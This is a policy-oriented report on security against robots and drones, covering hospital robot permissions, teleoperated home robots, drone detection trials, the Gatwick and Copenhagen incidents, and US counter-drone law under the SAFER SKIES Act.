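Narrow permissions help less if an intruder hijacks robot 7 through a software flaw, because the robot will keep receiving new jobs. At 16 similar jobs a day, it would have 32 door-hours, one-sixtieth of the figure under broad permissions. The access system would deny access to any door outside the current job, which could alert staff. But one of the permitted doors leads to the pharmacy, so door-hours understate the danger. Staff should load the robot at a hatch outside the pharmacy if they can.

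| What the intruder has | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential | All 80 doors until the hospital replaces the badge | Four doors for up to 30 minutes |
| Control of one robot | All 80 doors, with the robot's cameras and cargo | The doors for each job, with the cameras and cargo |
| Control of the fleet's server | All 80 doors, with all 20 robots | Possibly the same, if doors accept any job the server creates |

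The case in the last row is realistic. Cynerio found flaws, since fixed, in the server that controls Aethon's hospital robots, according to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. Those robots communicate with lifts, automatic doors and fire alarms (Paganini, 2022, *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*). Giving each robot a credential offers little protection if an intruder can create false jobs for the robots. The hospital could therefore have the access system check each job against the pharmacy's orders, which are kept in a separate system.

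Locks on the cargo limit the damage further. At Qilu Hospital in Qingdao, China, robots take intravenous medicines through doors and lifts to the wards, and only staff from the receiving department can open the compartments. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital also films the robots and records each delivery, and that staff take over by hand if a robot or lift fails. No robot failed in the three months studied, and the same seven delivery workers could serve 40 wards instead of 20. The study measured efficiency and errors but did not measure resistance to theft.

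### Who is steering a home robot

Homes rarely have access systems for machines, so residents depend on a robot's maker for information. For example, the company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000. When 1X began taking orders, Fortune (2025) reported that an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras for difficult chores. A year later, NEO was on sale but still worked under a remote operator, according to the Russian magazine Computerra.

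Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO's owner schedules the remote sessions, can close off rooms and can have the software blur people. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the robot's ears glow blue when an operator has permission to steer, and that the owner can end the session. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that a security breach is still possible, according to The Jerusalem Post.

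A resident can therefore find out when a remote session is due and whether the operator has permission to conduct it. None of these reports mentions a way to learn the operator's name or location, or whether anyone else is watching the same screen. A household that lets in a plumber can see the plumber and ask for identification. The light is also only as reliable as the software that controls it, and visitors have to know what blue means to understand it.

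Visitors are a particular difficulty because they have not agreed to the robot's data collection. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a study based on a literature review and focus groups, recommends telling people at the outset who will have access to the data. It also warns that domestic abusers could misuse a robot at home. An abuser who holds the robot's account also controls its privacy settings.

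Consent can also lapse. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that residents' understanding may change, while staff rotate and relatives come and go, so one signature when the robot arrives isn't enough. It recommends visible settings that people can reverse and a simple way to pause the sensors.

The same questions arise when robots deliver to people's homes. Two Chicago residents have brought class actions against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics in Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect biometric data without consent. *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras* (Neely, 2026) reports that the suits allege delivery robots scanned customers' faces and hands, and that one alleges remote operators could watch live. Both companies deny the claims and say the data is for navigation.

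### What an owner may do about an unwanted machine

The safest response is to keep the machine out or have its operator remove it. An owner can lock a gate, refuse a delivery or call the number on a robot's side. In Nevada, an owner who notifies a drone's operator that it may not fly over the property can sue over a later flight. Photographs and a note of the time help with any claim, especially if the machine leaves before the police arrive.

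Common law also allows some self-help, meaning action without a court's permission. An occupier can generally use reasonable force to remove an intruding object, so pushing a stalled robot off the drive should be lawful if it causes no needless damage. Froomkin and Colangelo ask whether a landowner may also hold a trespassing autonomous car as security for the damage it has done. The law long let farmers keep stray cattle until the owner paid for the crops they had eaten. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this rule to robots, and someone who locks up a harmless one may have to compensate its operator for lost business.

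Damaging a machine is much riskier. Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* quotes Calo as saying that tort law "frowns on self-help" and that an owner would probably need to face a threat to people or property before damaging a drone. Froomkin told GE that the owner may damage a drone only if its value is close to that of the harm it might do. An expensive-looking drone therefore has more protection than a cheap one, even if both intrude equally. When a man in Stanislaus County, California, had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, a small claims court found that he had acted unreasonably whether or not the drone was over his land.

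*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) discusses mistaken fears as well as real ones, since a person may reasonably but wrongly believe that a drone is spying. It argues for a broad right to defend one's privacy and for rules that make robots give clearer notice of what they can do. Clearer notice seems the better remedy, because a resident who could tell that a drone had no camera would have less reason to attack it. A resident who successfully defended against a neighbour's claim for damages could still be prosecuted under the federal laws against shooting down aircraft and jamming radio signals.

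## Detecting machines that do not cooperate

A landlord can turn away only the machines that somebody notices. Delivery robots are usually easy to notice because they come to a door, and Remote ID receivers detect drones that broadcast their identity. Detecting a drone that doesn't broadcast takes a watchful person or a sensor that works without the drone's cooperation. A good sensor can detect a machine, locate it and perhaps identify its type, but it can't determine what the operator intends.

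### What each sensor measures

Counter-drone systems use four main kinds of sensor, and different things can fool each of them.

| Sensor | What it measures | What people or software may take for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio waves that bounce back from an object | Birds and moving vehicles |
| Radio receiver | Signals between a drone and its controller | Other devices on the same frequencies, such as Wi-Fi routers |
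| Camera | Visible light or heat | Aeroplanes, balloons, birds and stars |
| Microphone | The sound of motors and propellers | Other motors, such as garden machinery |

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so an echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object about 150 metres away. Movement towards or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the echo, which gives the object's speed. Some drones are about the size and speed of a bird, so software has to tell them apart by how they move and by the rapid flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo.

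Some radio receivers compare the signals they pick up with a library of signals from known drones, which the maker must keep up to date. Others find the direction of the transmitter, and bearings taken from two places cross at its position. Receivers can also compare arrival times. If a signal reaches one receiver a microsecond before it reaches another, the transmitter is about 300 metres closer to the first. These methods can locate the controller as well as the drone. Radio detection works only if there is a radio link, so guards will depend more on other sensors as more drones fly on their own.

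A camera lets a person check what an object is. But a single camera doesn't measure distance, so nobody can work out the object's size from the picture alone. A two-metre-wide drone at 200 metres looks as wide as a 35-metre-wide airliner at 3,500 metres. Infrared cameras, which detect heat, work in the dark but have the same limitation.

Software can detect drones by comparing sound from microphones with recordings of drones. An array of microphones can also show which direction the sound is coming from. Wind and traffic make this harder, so microphones tend to work best in quiet places.

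### Missed detections and false alarms

A sensor can miss a drone that flies past, or it can give a false alarm when no drone is there. Suppose that 20 drones fly near an airport in a month and a sensor there gives 50 alerts, 16 of them for real drones. It has missed four of the 20 drones (20%), and 34 of its 50 alerts (68%) were false alarms. The percentage of alerts that are false depends on how many drones fly nearby, so a figure from a test site with many drones doesn't apply to an airport with few.

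Making a sensor more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a device that sounded its alarm constantly would detect every drone.

Combining sensors involves the same trade-off between missed drones and false alarms. Suppose a radar detects 80% of drones and a camera detects 70%, and that their misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger an alert, together they miss only 6% of drones, but the guard gets the false alarms of both. If both must detect the drone, they miss 44%, but a bird on the radar or a star in the camera no longer causes an alert by itself. In practice the misses are rarely independent, so adding a sensor usually helps less than this. A common compromise is to use the radar to point the camera at an object and have a person decide.

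The Danish armed forces reached a similar view after a wave of sightings in 2025. *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Defence Command's (Forsvarskommandoen) summary of its own evaluation, draws on Ukraine's experience and recommends a network of several types of sensor, including radar, optical and acoustic, with one system to combine their information.

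### The FAA's tests

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to test counter-drone equipment at five airports. The agency began in February 2022 and used Atlantic City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Seattle-Tacoma and Rickenbacker in Ohio, according to its *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. Lyons and Patterson's *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (2024) reports that the programme made 14,772 flights with 42 drones, using 13 locations and five flight patterns. It evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones, including radars, cameras and several types of radio receiver, and nine for stopping them.

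Thirteen of the 21 detection technologies (62%) completed the FAA's testing programme. Companies dropped out mainly because of radio problems or poor performance, and another seven withdrew before signing a contract. A system could complete the programme and still miss many drones, so the 62% does not measure accuracy. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that the FAA was still analysing how well the equipment had performed.

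The agency's test design could measure missed detections well, because the testers knew where their own drones were. Measuring false alarms is harder, because they also have to know that no other drone was nearby when an alert sounded. Lyons and Patterson list "extraneous signals" among their first observations but give no rate for either kind of error. They planned to turn the results into a performance standard for airports, without ranking or approving products.

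The FAA then moved its tests away from airports, starting in Alaska. From 14 to 25 April 2025, ASSURE flew several large drones and more than 100 shop-bought ones near the ferry terminal at Cape May, New Jersey (FAA, 2025). The drones weighed from under a pound to nearly 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), and the detection equipment included Remote ID receivers, a microphone array and a radar, as Muntean reported for CNN in *FAA tests drone detection equipment in New Jersey after unexplained drone sightings*. The aim was to test detection in a coastal climate with heavy boat traffic, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA and ASSURE Announce UAS Detection Testing at Cape May Ferry Terminal*. Conditions differ at each site in the series, and the FAA (2025) chose the next one, in New Mexico, for its heat and dry air.

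The Cape May flights took place only in the daytime on weekdays. Many of the New Jersey reports of the previous winter concerned lights at night, so the trial couldn't show how well the equipment would have identified them. The announcements also give no results. In March 2026 the FAA told GAO, which had recommended work on drone traffic at airports, that research on detection was still under way and would inform a new strategy. FAA's *In the Spotlight* describes counter-drone trials that the Transportation Security Administration led at a Florida air base in July 2026. Until somebody publishes error rates, an airport that buys a system has to rely heavily on the seller's figures or run its own tests.

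### Gatwick and New Jersey

It is hard to establish afterwards what people saw, even when there are many sightings. In December 2018, Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, closed after reports of drones. Thompson (2019) reports in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue* that Sussex Police had 129 separate sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, such as a pilot, airport workers and airport police. The sightings fell into 12 periods of between seven and 45 minutes over three days, and in six of these periods witnesses saw two drones at once. The police concluded that at least two drones had been flying. They investigated and ruled out 96 people, and never found the operator.

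This conclusion relies on witness accounts. Airport staff have plenty of practice recognising aircraft, but not necessarily small drones at a distance. They also look up more often once they know that someone has reported a drone. The chief constable acknowledged early on that some sightings might have been of police drones, although the force maintained that illegal drones had caused the disruption, according to AirlineRatings' *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*. Police also ruled out two damaged drones they had recovered nearby.

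The public still can't check much of the evidence. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a February 2026 decision by the UK's information regulator, concerned a request for Border Force material on the incident and recorded the Home Office as saying that it held no photographs or video covered by the request. The police could still hold footage. That month, ICO's *Department For Transport* (2026) rejected the department's claim that national security justified withholding its documents on the lessons of Gatwick, but accepted a different exemption for material relating to security bodies. Several people reported seeing two drones at once, so someone was probably flying drones at Gatwick, but it is much less certain how many of the 129 sightings were of those drones.

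In May 2023, 12 inbound flights diverted from Gatwick after reports of a drone that turned out to be balloons, according to DroneXL's *A Disruptive Incident at Gatwick* (2023).

In late 2024, the public sent in more than 5,000 tips about possible drones over New Jersey. A joint federal statement quoted by Fox News found nothing anomalous. It attributed the sightings to a mixture of things, including hobbyist and police drones, but did not match each report to an aircraft. Some residents had described drones six feet (1.8 metres) across. Such size estimates, like a camera's, are unreliable because a witness rarely knows how far away a light is.

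### Denmark and Luxembourg

On 22 September 2025, objects over Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours. The next day, police said "a capable operator" appeared to have flown the drones (*Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by 'capable operator', Danish police say*, TimesLIVE, 2025). The prime minister called it the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure to date. Within two weeks, the broadcaster DR had found that several of the Danish sightings were ordinary aircraft (DroneXL, 2025).

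Over nine months, Copenhagen police interviewed witnesses, watched video and reviewed technical data on air and ship traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). They closed the case in June 2026 without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity, Jeppesen and Rasmussen reported for Reuters in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). By then, eight of the country's 12 police districts had reached conclusions, and none could establish that illegal drones had flown, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). One district had checked radar and phone data as well as video and witness statements.

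The Danish military was more confident about its own bases. It received nearly 200 reports from its units between 22 September and 6 October. Based on soldiers' accounts and technical information, Forsvarskommandoen concluded that soldiers had seen drones in several cases, but that other reports probably concerned something else, perhaps including a glider. This is compatible with the police findings, because the police were looking for proof of a crime and their best-known case concerned a civilian airport, not a base. The published summary doesn't include the technical information, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

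At about 20:05 on 28 September, an employee at the Borris training area noticed a flying object, and a flight-tracking service showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw an object that witnesses placed at 150 to 200 metres. Experienced soldiers watched it for about five minutes under a clear sky, then fired 43 rifle shots at it at about 20:20. Witnesses said it filled most or all of the rifle's sight. The Defence Command later found no relevant flights over Borris at the time of the shooting and thought it unlikely that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft. The published account doesn't establish what the object was. The command now wants equipment that measures the distance to an object and records radar tracks, pictures and sound.

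The command also found two problems unrelated to the quality of its sensors. It didn't know how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it couldn't tell how unusual that autumn was. And it had no rigorous way to assess reports, which increased while it was sending out extra soldiers to watch the sky. Units at first filed every report as a "drone incident". On 29 September the military changed the heading to "report of air observation", and the next day it began assessing how likely each object was to be a drone. Airports could copy this change at almost no cost.

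Much the same happened in Luxembourg a year later. Its airport closed on the evening of 18 September 2026 after people reported drones. The government confirmed the sightings the next day, and its crisis unit said they were made with the naked eye, according to Tageblatt's *Mit bloßem Auge* (2026). Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Steps Up Security Response Following Drone Sightings* (2026) quoted the prime minister, Luc Frieden, as speaking of "potentially bigger drones". He later said they were one to two metres across and were not shop-bought.

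On 23 November he told members of parliament that technical analysis could neither confirm nor refute the sightings. The authorities, with help from foreign agencies, had found no radio frequencies that they could attribute to drones (Marques, *Alerte aux drones*, 2026). They did this analysis afterwards and could use only what equipment had recorded at the time, so the result is weak evidence for or against the presence of drones. Several members of parliament disputed the government's account (Gordon, *Le gouvernement ne peut pas confirmer la présence de drones au Findel*). The government has budgeted €10 million for 2027 to strengthen drone detection and defence.

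None of these inquiries found an operator, and none reported catching a drone that it could link to the sightings. Physical evidence is easier to obtain when police prepare in advance. Commercial UAV News reported that authorities in North Texas seized 94 drones around a stadium and a fan area during the 2026 World Cup.

### What a closure costs

Airports close on unconfirmed reports because a collision could kill hundreds of people, but closures are expensive. Police said the Gatwick closure lasted 30 hours and disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. The Independent put the cost to airlines at about £50 million, or roughly £50,000 per flight. EasyJet alone reported losing £15 million, a member of the House of Lords noted in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Harris of Haringey* (2019). The police operation and investigation cost £790,000.

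The later closures were shorter. The four-hour closure at Copenhagen affected about 20,000 passengers (Rothe, *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic*, 2025). Luxembourg airport reopened at about 01:20 after 19 flights had diverted, and the national airline counted more than 1,800 affected passengers (The Brussels Times, *Luxembourg airport suspends flights due to drone activity, including to Brussels*, 2026).

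Detection equipment could pay for itself by helping airports reopen sooner. Gatwick reopened after military and private teams had installed equipment there. When a sensor detects nothing, the result is more reassuring if the sensor rarely misses drones. Suppose an airport manager thinks a reported object is equally likely to be a drone or something harmless, and the sensor then detects nothing. If the sensor detects 90% of drones, the chance that a drone is there falls from 50% to about 9%. If it detects only half, the chance falls to 33%, and few managers would reopen a runway at that level of risk. This is another reason to publish test results, since managers need a sensor's detection rate to estimate the remaining risk.

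### Detecting robots on the ground

Robots on the ground are easier to see than those in the air. A guard who sees a delivery robot in the lobby can tell what it is, roughly how big it is and where it is heading. Radar and microphones would add little among people, trolleys and lifts. Ordinary cameras already cover many entrances, and owners can generally use them more freely than equipment that intercepts radio signals.

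Governments have begun to treat ground machines as part of the same problem as aerial drones. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) refers to drones "in the air, at sea or on land", and a July 2026 report from the French Senate notes that armies increasingly use them on land. Military experience transfers poorly to cities, though, because soldiers can treat an unknown machine near their lines as hostile, while almost every robot on a pavement is doing a lawful job.

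A missed detection in a building means that a robot has entered without anyone realizing it didn't belong there. It may have been in plain view, because people stop noticing machines they see every day. A false alarm means that staff stop a robot that is allowed to be there. On a campus with 1,500 robot deliveries a day, software that wrongly flagged one delivery in 100 would send staff after 15 permitted robots daily, and staff would soon stop responding.

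Humanoid robots are harder to classify because security software that detects people may count them as people. An operator reading the alerts would then not know that a machine was in the corridor. A visible marker, as China's ethics guidelines recommend, would help someone watching the video identify the robot, provided the camera could see the marker.

Comparing records is more promising than adding sensors. If the camera shows robot 41 in the lobby while the delivery company's map shows it across town, either the robot in the lobby is a copy or the company's data is wrong. Landlords would need the company's cooperation for these checks, and the checks would still miss a hijacked robot that stayed on its usual route and only took pictures.

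## The legal power to stop a drone

A stadium's security staff may detect a drone and locate its operator without having the legal power to bring it down. In the United States, stopping a drone in flight is a federal crime for almost everyone. Since December 2025, state and local police and prison officers have been able to qualify for an exception, but few have finished the required training.

### Why stopping a drone is usually a crime

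US law classifies a drone as an aircraft, so the laws that protect airliners also protect a hobbyist's camera drone. Other laws protect a drone's radio link and software. The Congressional Research Service and C-UAS Hub's *Title 10 U.S. Code Section 130i* (2016) list most of the laws in the table below, and the last row comes from the Communications Act.

| Action | Federal law it may break |
|---|---|
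| Reading the signals between a drone and its controller | The Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap Statute, which restrict intercepting and logging communications |
| Breaking into the drone's software | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Taking control of the drone in flight | The law against aircraft piracy |
| Disrupting satellite signals | The law against interfering with satellites |
| Damaging or destroying the drone | The law against destroying aircraft |
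| Jamming the drone's radio link | Section 333, which bans wilful interference with authorised radio communications |

Detecting a drone can be illegal, even if nobody tries to stop it. A police force that decodes a drone's control signals may be intercepting a private communication. Radar, cameras and microphones don't raise this problem, and neither does receiving Remote ID's public broadcasts.

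### Who has an exception

Congress made the first exceptions for federal agencies. In 2016 it gave the Defense Department the power to protect designated sites, and in 2018 it gave the Justice Department and DHS similar powers. These agencies could not meet the demand. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* reports that since 2018 venues have asked the FBI and DHS for help against drones 121,000 times and received it 77 times, or about once in 1,600 requests. Hardee and Torphy's figures, which count eligible events rather than requests, give an even smaller share.

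No police force could stop a drone on its own authority until the SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025, though some local officers worked on FBI task forces under federal authority. The amended statute, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* in the U.S. Code, lets trained state, local, tribal and territorial officers detect a drone, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate it, and use reasonable force to destroy it. They may use these powers only against a credible threat to people, facilities, large events, critical infrastructure or prisons. The local powers expire at the end of 2031.

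The Act also extended the powers of the Justice Department and DHS, which may now act to enforce the law or protect the public even away from designated sites. In August 2026 an FBI team went to wildfires near Spokane, Washington, and detected 41 unauthorised drones, according to *FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* (2026). The Act gives no such power to private guards, landlords or stadium owners.

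Congress allowed 180 days for the training procedures. The two departments issued an interim rule on 1 July 2026, about two weeks late and nearly three weeks into the football World Cup. The rule took effect immediately, and the departments accepted comments until 4 September.

### One match under the interim rule

Suppose a city police force wants to protect a football match from drones. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124* requires the force to first adopt a written policy, have its lawyer review it, and confirm on a federal website that it has done both. Officers who will only detect drones and warn their operators take a free online course and receive a Detection and Warning Certification.

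An officer who will disrupt or take over a drone also needs a Mitigation Certification. This requires two weeks at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and an FAA remote pilot certificate. The certified officer must give the command personally, so a contractor or a supervised colleague can't do it. This also seems to rule out equipment that acts by itself.

Police may use only counter-drone equipment covered by federal lists. The Authorized Technologies List names categories of equipment, and the Authorized Systems List names particular models that federal agencies have evaluated. If the Authorized Systems List has no models in a category yet, police may use any model in that category once the officer has had the manufacturer's training. This exception helps little with jammers, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, has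 given police temporary permission only for models on the Authorized Systems List.

By 10 September the force must send advance notice to the FBI, DHS, the FAA and the FCC through one website. By 3 October it must submit an operations plan signed by a senior official and certified by a lawyer. The FBI and DHS use these documents to avoid clashes with federal operations, but they do not approve the plan. If an FBI counter-drone team also covers the match, the police work under its direction.

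At 8 p.m. a drone enters the closed airspace around a stadium. Its signals show that the controller is in a nearby car park, and officers set off on foot. The police may act against the drone itself only if it poses a credible threat, meaning an "articulable risk" to safety or security that a reasonable person with the officer's training would recognise. Evidence of a threat can include flying in closed airspace, carrying an odd payload or failing to respond to warnings. Past incursions at the stadium are not enough, because there must be evidence that this drone poses a risk now. One strong sign can suffice, so a hobbyist's drone hovering over the car park might still meet the test, but the officers on foot could probably deal with that.

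If they instead find the car park empty, and the drone heads for the crowd with a package underneath, the certified officer must check that it isn't a known, authorised aircraft, such as a broadcaster's drone, and should try to warn the operator if there is time. The officer must then use the least disruptive method that will work, and must not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does. Taking control of the drone and landing it on empty ground is more likely to meet these conditions than shooting it down over a full stand, which would often fail them. The police commander may tell the officer to hold off, but can't order action if the officer judges that the conditions for it are not met, and the force may not punish an honest refusal.

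The officer takes control of the drone at 8.10 p.m. The force must notify the FAA by 8.15, or as soon as practicable, and again when the action ends. If officers suspect that the package is a bomb, an accredited bomb squad deals with it. The force must send the FBI and DHS a report of the threat, the equipment and any damage by 8.10 on Monday evening. If the equipment had disrupted another aircraft or injured someone, the force would have had to tell both agencies immediately.

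A force that gave no advance notice may act against an imminent risk to life, but must then make the notifications within two hours. This exception applies only if the force has a certified officer and authorised equipment. An officer with only the online certificate may not interfere with the drone's flight, even if it is approaching a crowd. Anyone who knowingly skips the required coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that a force acting in good faith avoids the fine for a first procedural violation if it reports itself.

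### Who has the training

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Huntsville centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) counts more than 18,500 police and prison agencies that depend on the centre, so about 1 in 400 had a trained officer. The first class of about 12 officers graduated in November 2025. At the pace of its first eight months, the centre would need about 200 years to train one officer for every agency.

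That pace will surely rise. Not every agency needs its own certified officer, because the rule lets certified forces protect other towns under written agreements. But a force that runs its own operations needs several trained officers to cover different shifts. Rohlfing adds that $500 million in federal grants for counter-drone equipment depends on the same certification, so money can be available to a force before any of its officers can qualify for it.

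Demand for training places continued after the World Cup. On 6 October, 29 governors asked for more seats at the centre, regional training, wider access for the National Guard and a dedicated course for prison staff, according to Walsh (2026), *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*. The July rule already describes a shorter one. Later that month Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, still cited the July figure of 46 agencies and called the single site an unnecessary bottleneck. The rule allows the attorney general to authorise other federal training sites but does not require anyone to open them.

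Rohlfing would go further and let states run the course with federally certified instructors. He rejects the objection that standards would drift, arguing that states already teach the federal system for managing emergencies without losing consistency. The comparison is weak because the drone course qualifies people to jam radio signals over a crowd, so teaching it badly is more dangerous. Extra federal sites would relieve part of the shortage with less risk.

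The online detection course has no such bottleneck, so many more forces could soon be able to locate a drone's operator lawfully. Judging by the World Cup, locating the operator will often be enough.

### Results from the World Cup

The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones during the World Cup and seized more than 700, according to Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). It seized 59 in Los Angeles over the tournament's 39 days (ABC7 Los Angeles, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*, 2026). In Kansas City, police with $14 million in federal funding worked beside FBI teams with sensors and jammers. A week into the tournament, the FBI had detected 22 drones there and seized 16, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026).

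Most of the seizures probably did not involve force. The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) reports that officials credited "Ground Intercept Teams", who go to the operator. In early July, DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reported that authorities had mitigated more than 300 drones without force. That count could include electronic takeovers, so it doesn't show how many operators landed their drones when an officer asked.

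These totals don't show how much danger the crowds were in. About 900 detected drones were not seized, and the announcements omit what happened to them. The Drone Girl describes high-risk unauthorised flights as "a small slice of the total". The results also don't test the new local powers, because the interim rule came into force halfway through the tournament and local officers could already serve on federal task forces.

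### Side effects

Every method of stopping a drone can harm someone other than its operator.

| Method | Main side effects |
|---|---|
| Radio jamming | Disrupted phones, emergency radios and lawful drones |
| Electronic takeover | Interception of other people's signals, or control of the wrong drone |
| False navigation signals | Wrong positions for aircraft, ships and phones |
| Nets | A falling drone or net |
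| Gunfire and other projectiles | Stray shots and falling debris |
| Lasers | Danger to aircraft and people's eyes, and burning debris |

The best method therefore depends on the place. A net may be safe over an empty prison yard but not over a stadium stand. Lawful drones are also at risk if officers mistake them for threats, as the operators of the military laser did at Fort Hancock in February 2026.

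Nine months after that, five federal departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone equipment without endangering aircraft or navigation equipment. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) quotes the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying that the agreement establishes a consistent process. The release also says that the government has completed a safety assessment of the military's laser. According to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), the announcement identifies no new or imminent threat. The agreement could prevent another incident like the one at Fort Hancock if it makes agencies share flight plans before they use force. The laser assessment alone would not prevent one, because the mistake at Fort Hancock was about whose drone it was.

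Choosing how to stop a drone is harder when it flies by itself. There may be no operator to hear a warning, and methods that interfere with the control link are less effective. Officers may be left with only physical methods, which are the most dangerous over a crowd.

### The mobile industry's challenge

On 2 July 2026, the day after the interim rule came out, the FCC took four steps to let police use radio equipment against drones. FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* describes them:

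- Companies may sell and import equipment on the Authorized Systems List before it has ordinary FCC approval.
- Police and prison officers have temporary permission to use the listed equipment nationwide.
- Officers who jam signals under the SAFER SKIES Act are not liable under Section 333.
- Companies may test jammers on drones that they control themselves.

The temporary permission lasts 180 days. If that period runs from 2 July, it ends on 29 December 2026 unless the FCC extends it.

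CTIA, the trade association of the US mobile industry, asked the FCC in August to reconsider all four steps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA wants police to notify or coordinate with affected radio users before jamming, and to stop if they cause harmful interference. It also wants a monitored pilot programme before wider use. These requests seem reasonable, since a jammer that cut off phones in a stadium could stop people from calling an ambulance. The interim rule requires an interference evaluation before a jammer joins the list of approved models, but that evaluation can't cover every place where police might use the jammer.

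CTIA argues that Congress exempted local officers from the wiretap, computer-misuse, satellite and aircraft laws but not from Section 333. The FCC's staff answered that officers working under federal supervision share the federal government's immunity. CTIA replies that this immunity covers only the federal government's agents, and that local police act for themselves. The interim rule supports CTIA on this point, because it describes a local force at a federally led event as acting "under its own certified authority".

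The FCC has a better argument in the statute itself, which lets trained officers disrupt a drone by "causing interference with" the radio communications that control it. Congress is unlikely to have authorised this while intending Section 333 to forbid it. But that argument supports interference only with the drone's own link, not with the phones of 60,000 spectators. CTIA also argues that the ruling on testing conflicts with a federal appeals court's decision that the ban covers interference with one's own equipment. The FCC accepted replies on the petitions until 29 September.

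### Privacy and protest

The new powers let local police read a drone's control signals without going to a judge first. The interim rule requires them to delete records of these signals within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a criminal investigation. It also bars them from using the records to investigate crimes unrelated to drones and from running a counter-drone operation solely to gather evidence.

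The rule also protects speech. Suppose that a week after the match, a protester films a march outside the stadium with a drone. Officers may not count the protest as evidence of a threat, or use the data to keep records on people because they took part. They also may not use counter-drone powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their rights to free speech and assembly. The word "solely" weakens this protection, since police could usually cite a safety reason as well. If flights over the march were restricted, for example, they could cite the drone's presence in closed airspace, which the rule lists as a threat indicator.

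Enforcement is the weakest part. The fines of up to $100,000 apply to skipped federal coordination, not to breaches of the speech or privacy rules. For those breaches, the government can audit a force or suspend its certification. The rule does not give the protester a right to sue, although other laws may. Police also have to keep many operational details secret because criminals could exploit them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to discover misuse. Publishing the number of seizures at protests, without locations or equipment, would reveal little to criminals.

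### Britain's approach

British law also forbids private jamming. Under the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, a police officer who has reasonable grounds to link a drone to an offence can order the person controlling it to land it. To interfere with the drone or its signals, the police rely on an authorisation under the Police Act 1997, normally from a senior officer. The American system also requires a senior official's signature, but the person operating the counter-drone equipment must hold a federal certificate as well. British police don't have to wait for places at a single school, but public safety depends more on how well each force trains its own staff.

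### Who may stop a ground robot

The SAFER SKIES Act and the interim rule cover only unmanned aircraft. No similar federal scheme certifies officers or approves equipment to stop delivery robots or humanoids, or collects reports. The laws against destroying and hijacking aircraft don't apply to these machines, so an officer doesn't need a federal exception to block a robot's path or press its stop button.

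Police rely on ordinary powers to stop a robot. They can enforce traffic law, order an operator to halt the machine, and act in an emergency to protect life. They can seize a robot with a warrant, as evidence during an arrest, or as abandoned property, subject to the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures. Cities can also control robots through permits, which let Los Angeles order a company to deactivate its robots in an area. On private land, the owner may refuse entry and use limited force to remove the machine.

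These powers are usually enough against something that moves at walking pace, but it is less clear whether they cover electronic methods. A police force that bought a jammer for drones could not rely on the FCC's July ruling to use it on a robot at the stadium gate, because the ruling's immunity depends on the SAFER SKIES Act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised police work, but a court might still expect officers to get a warrant before taking over a company's robot.

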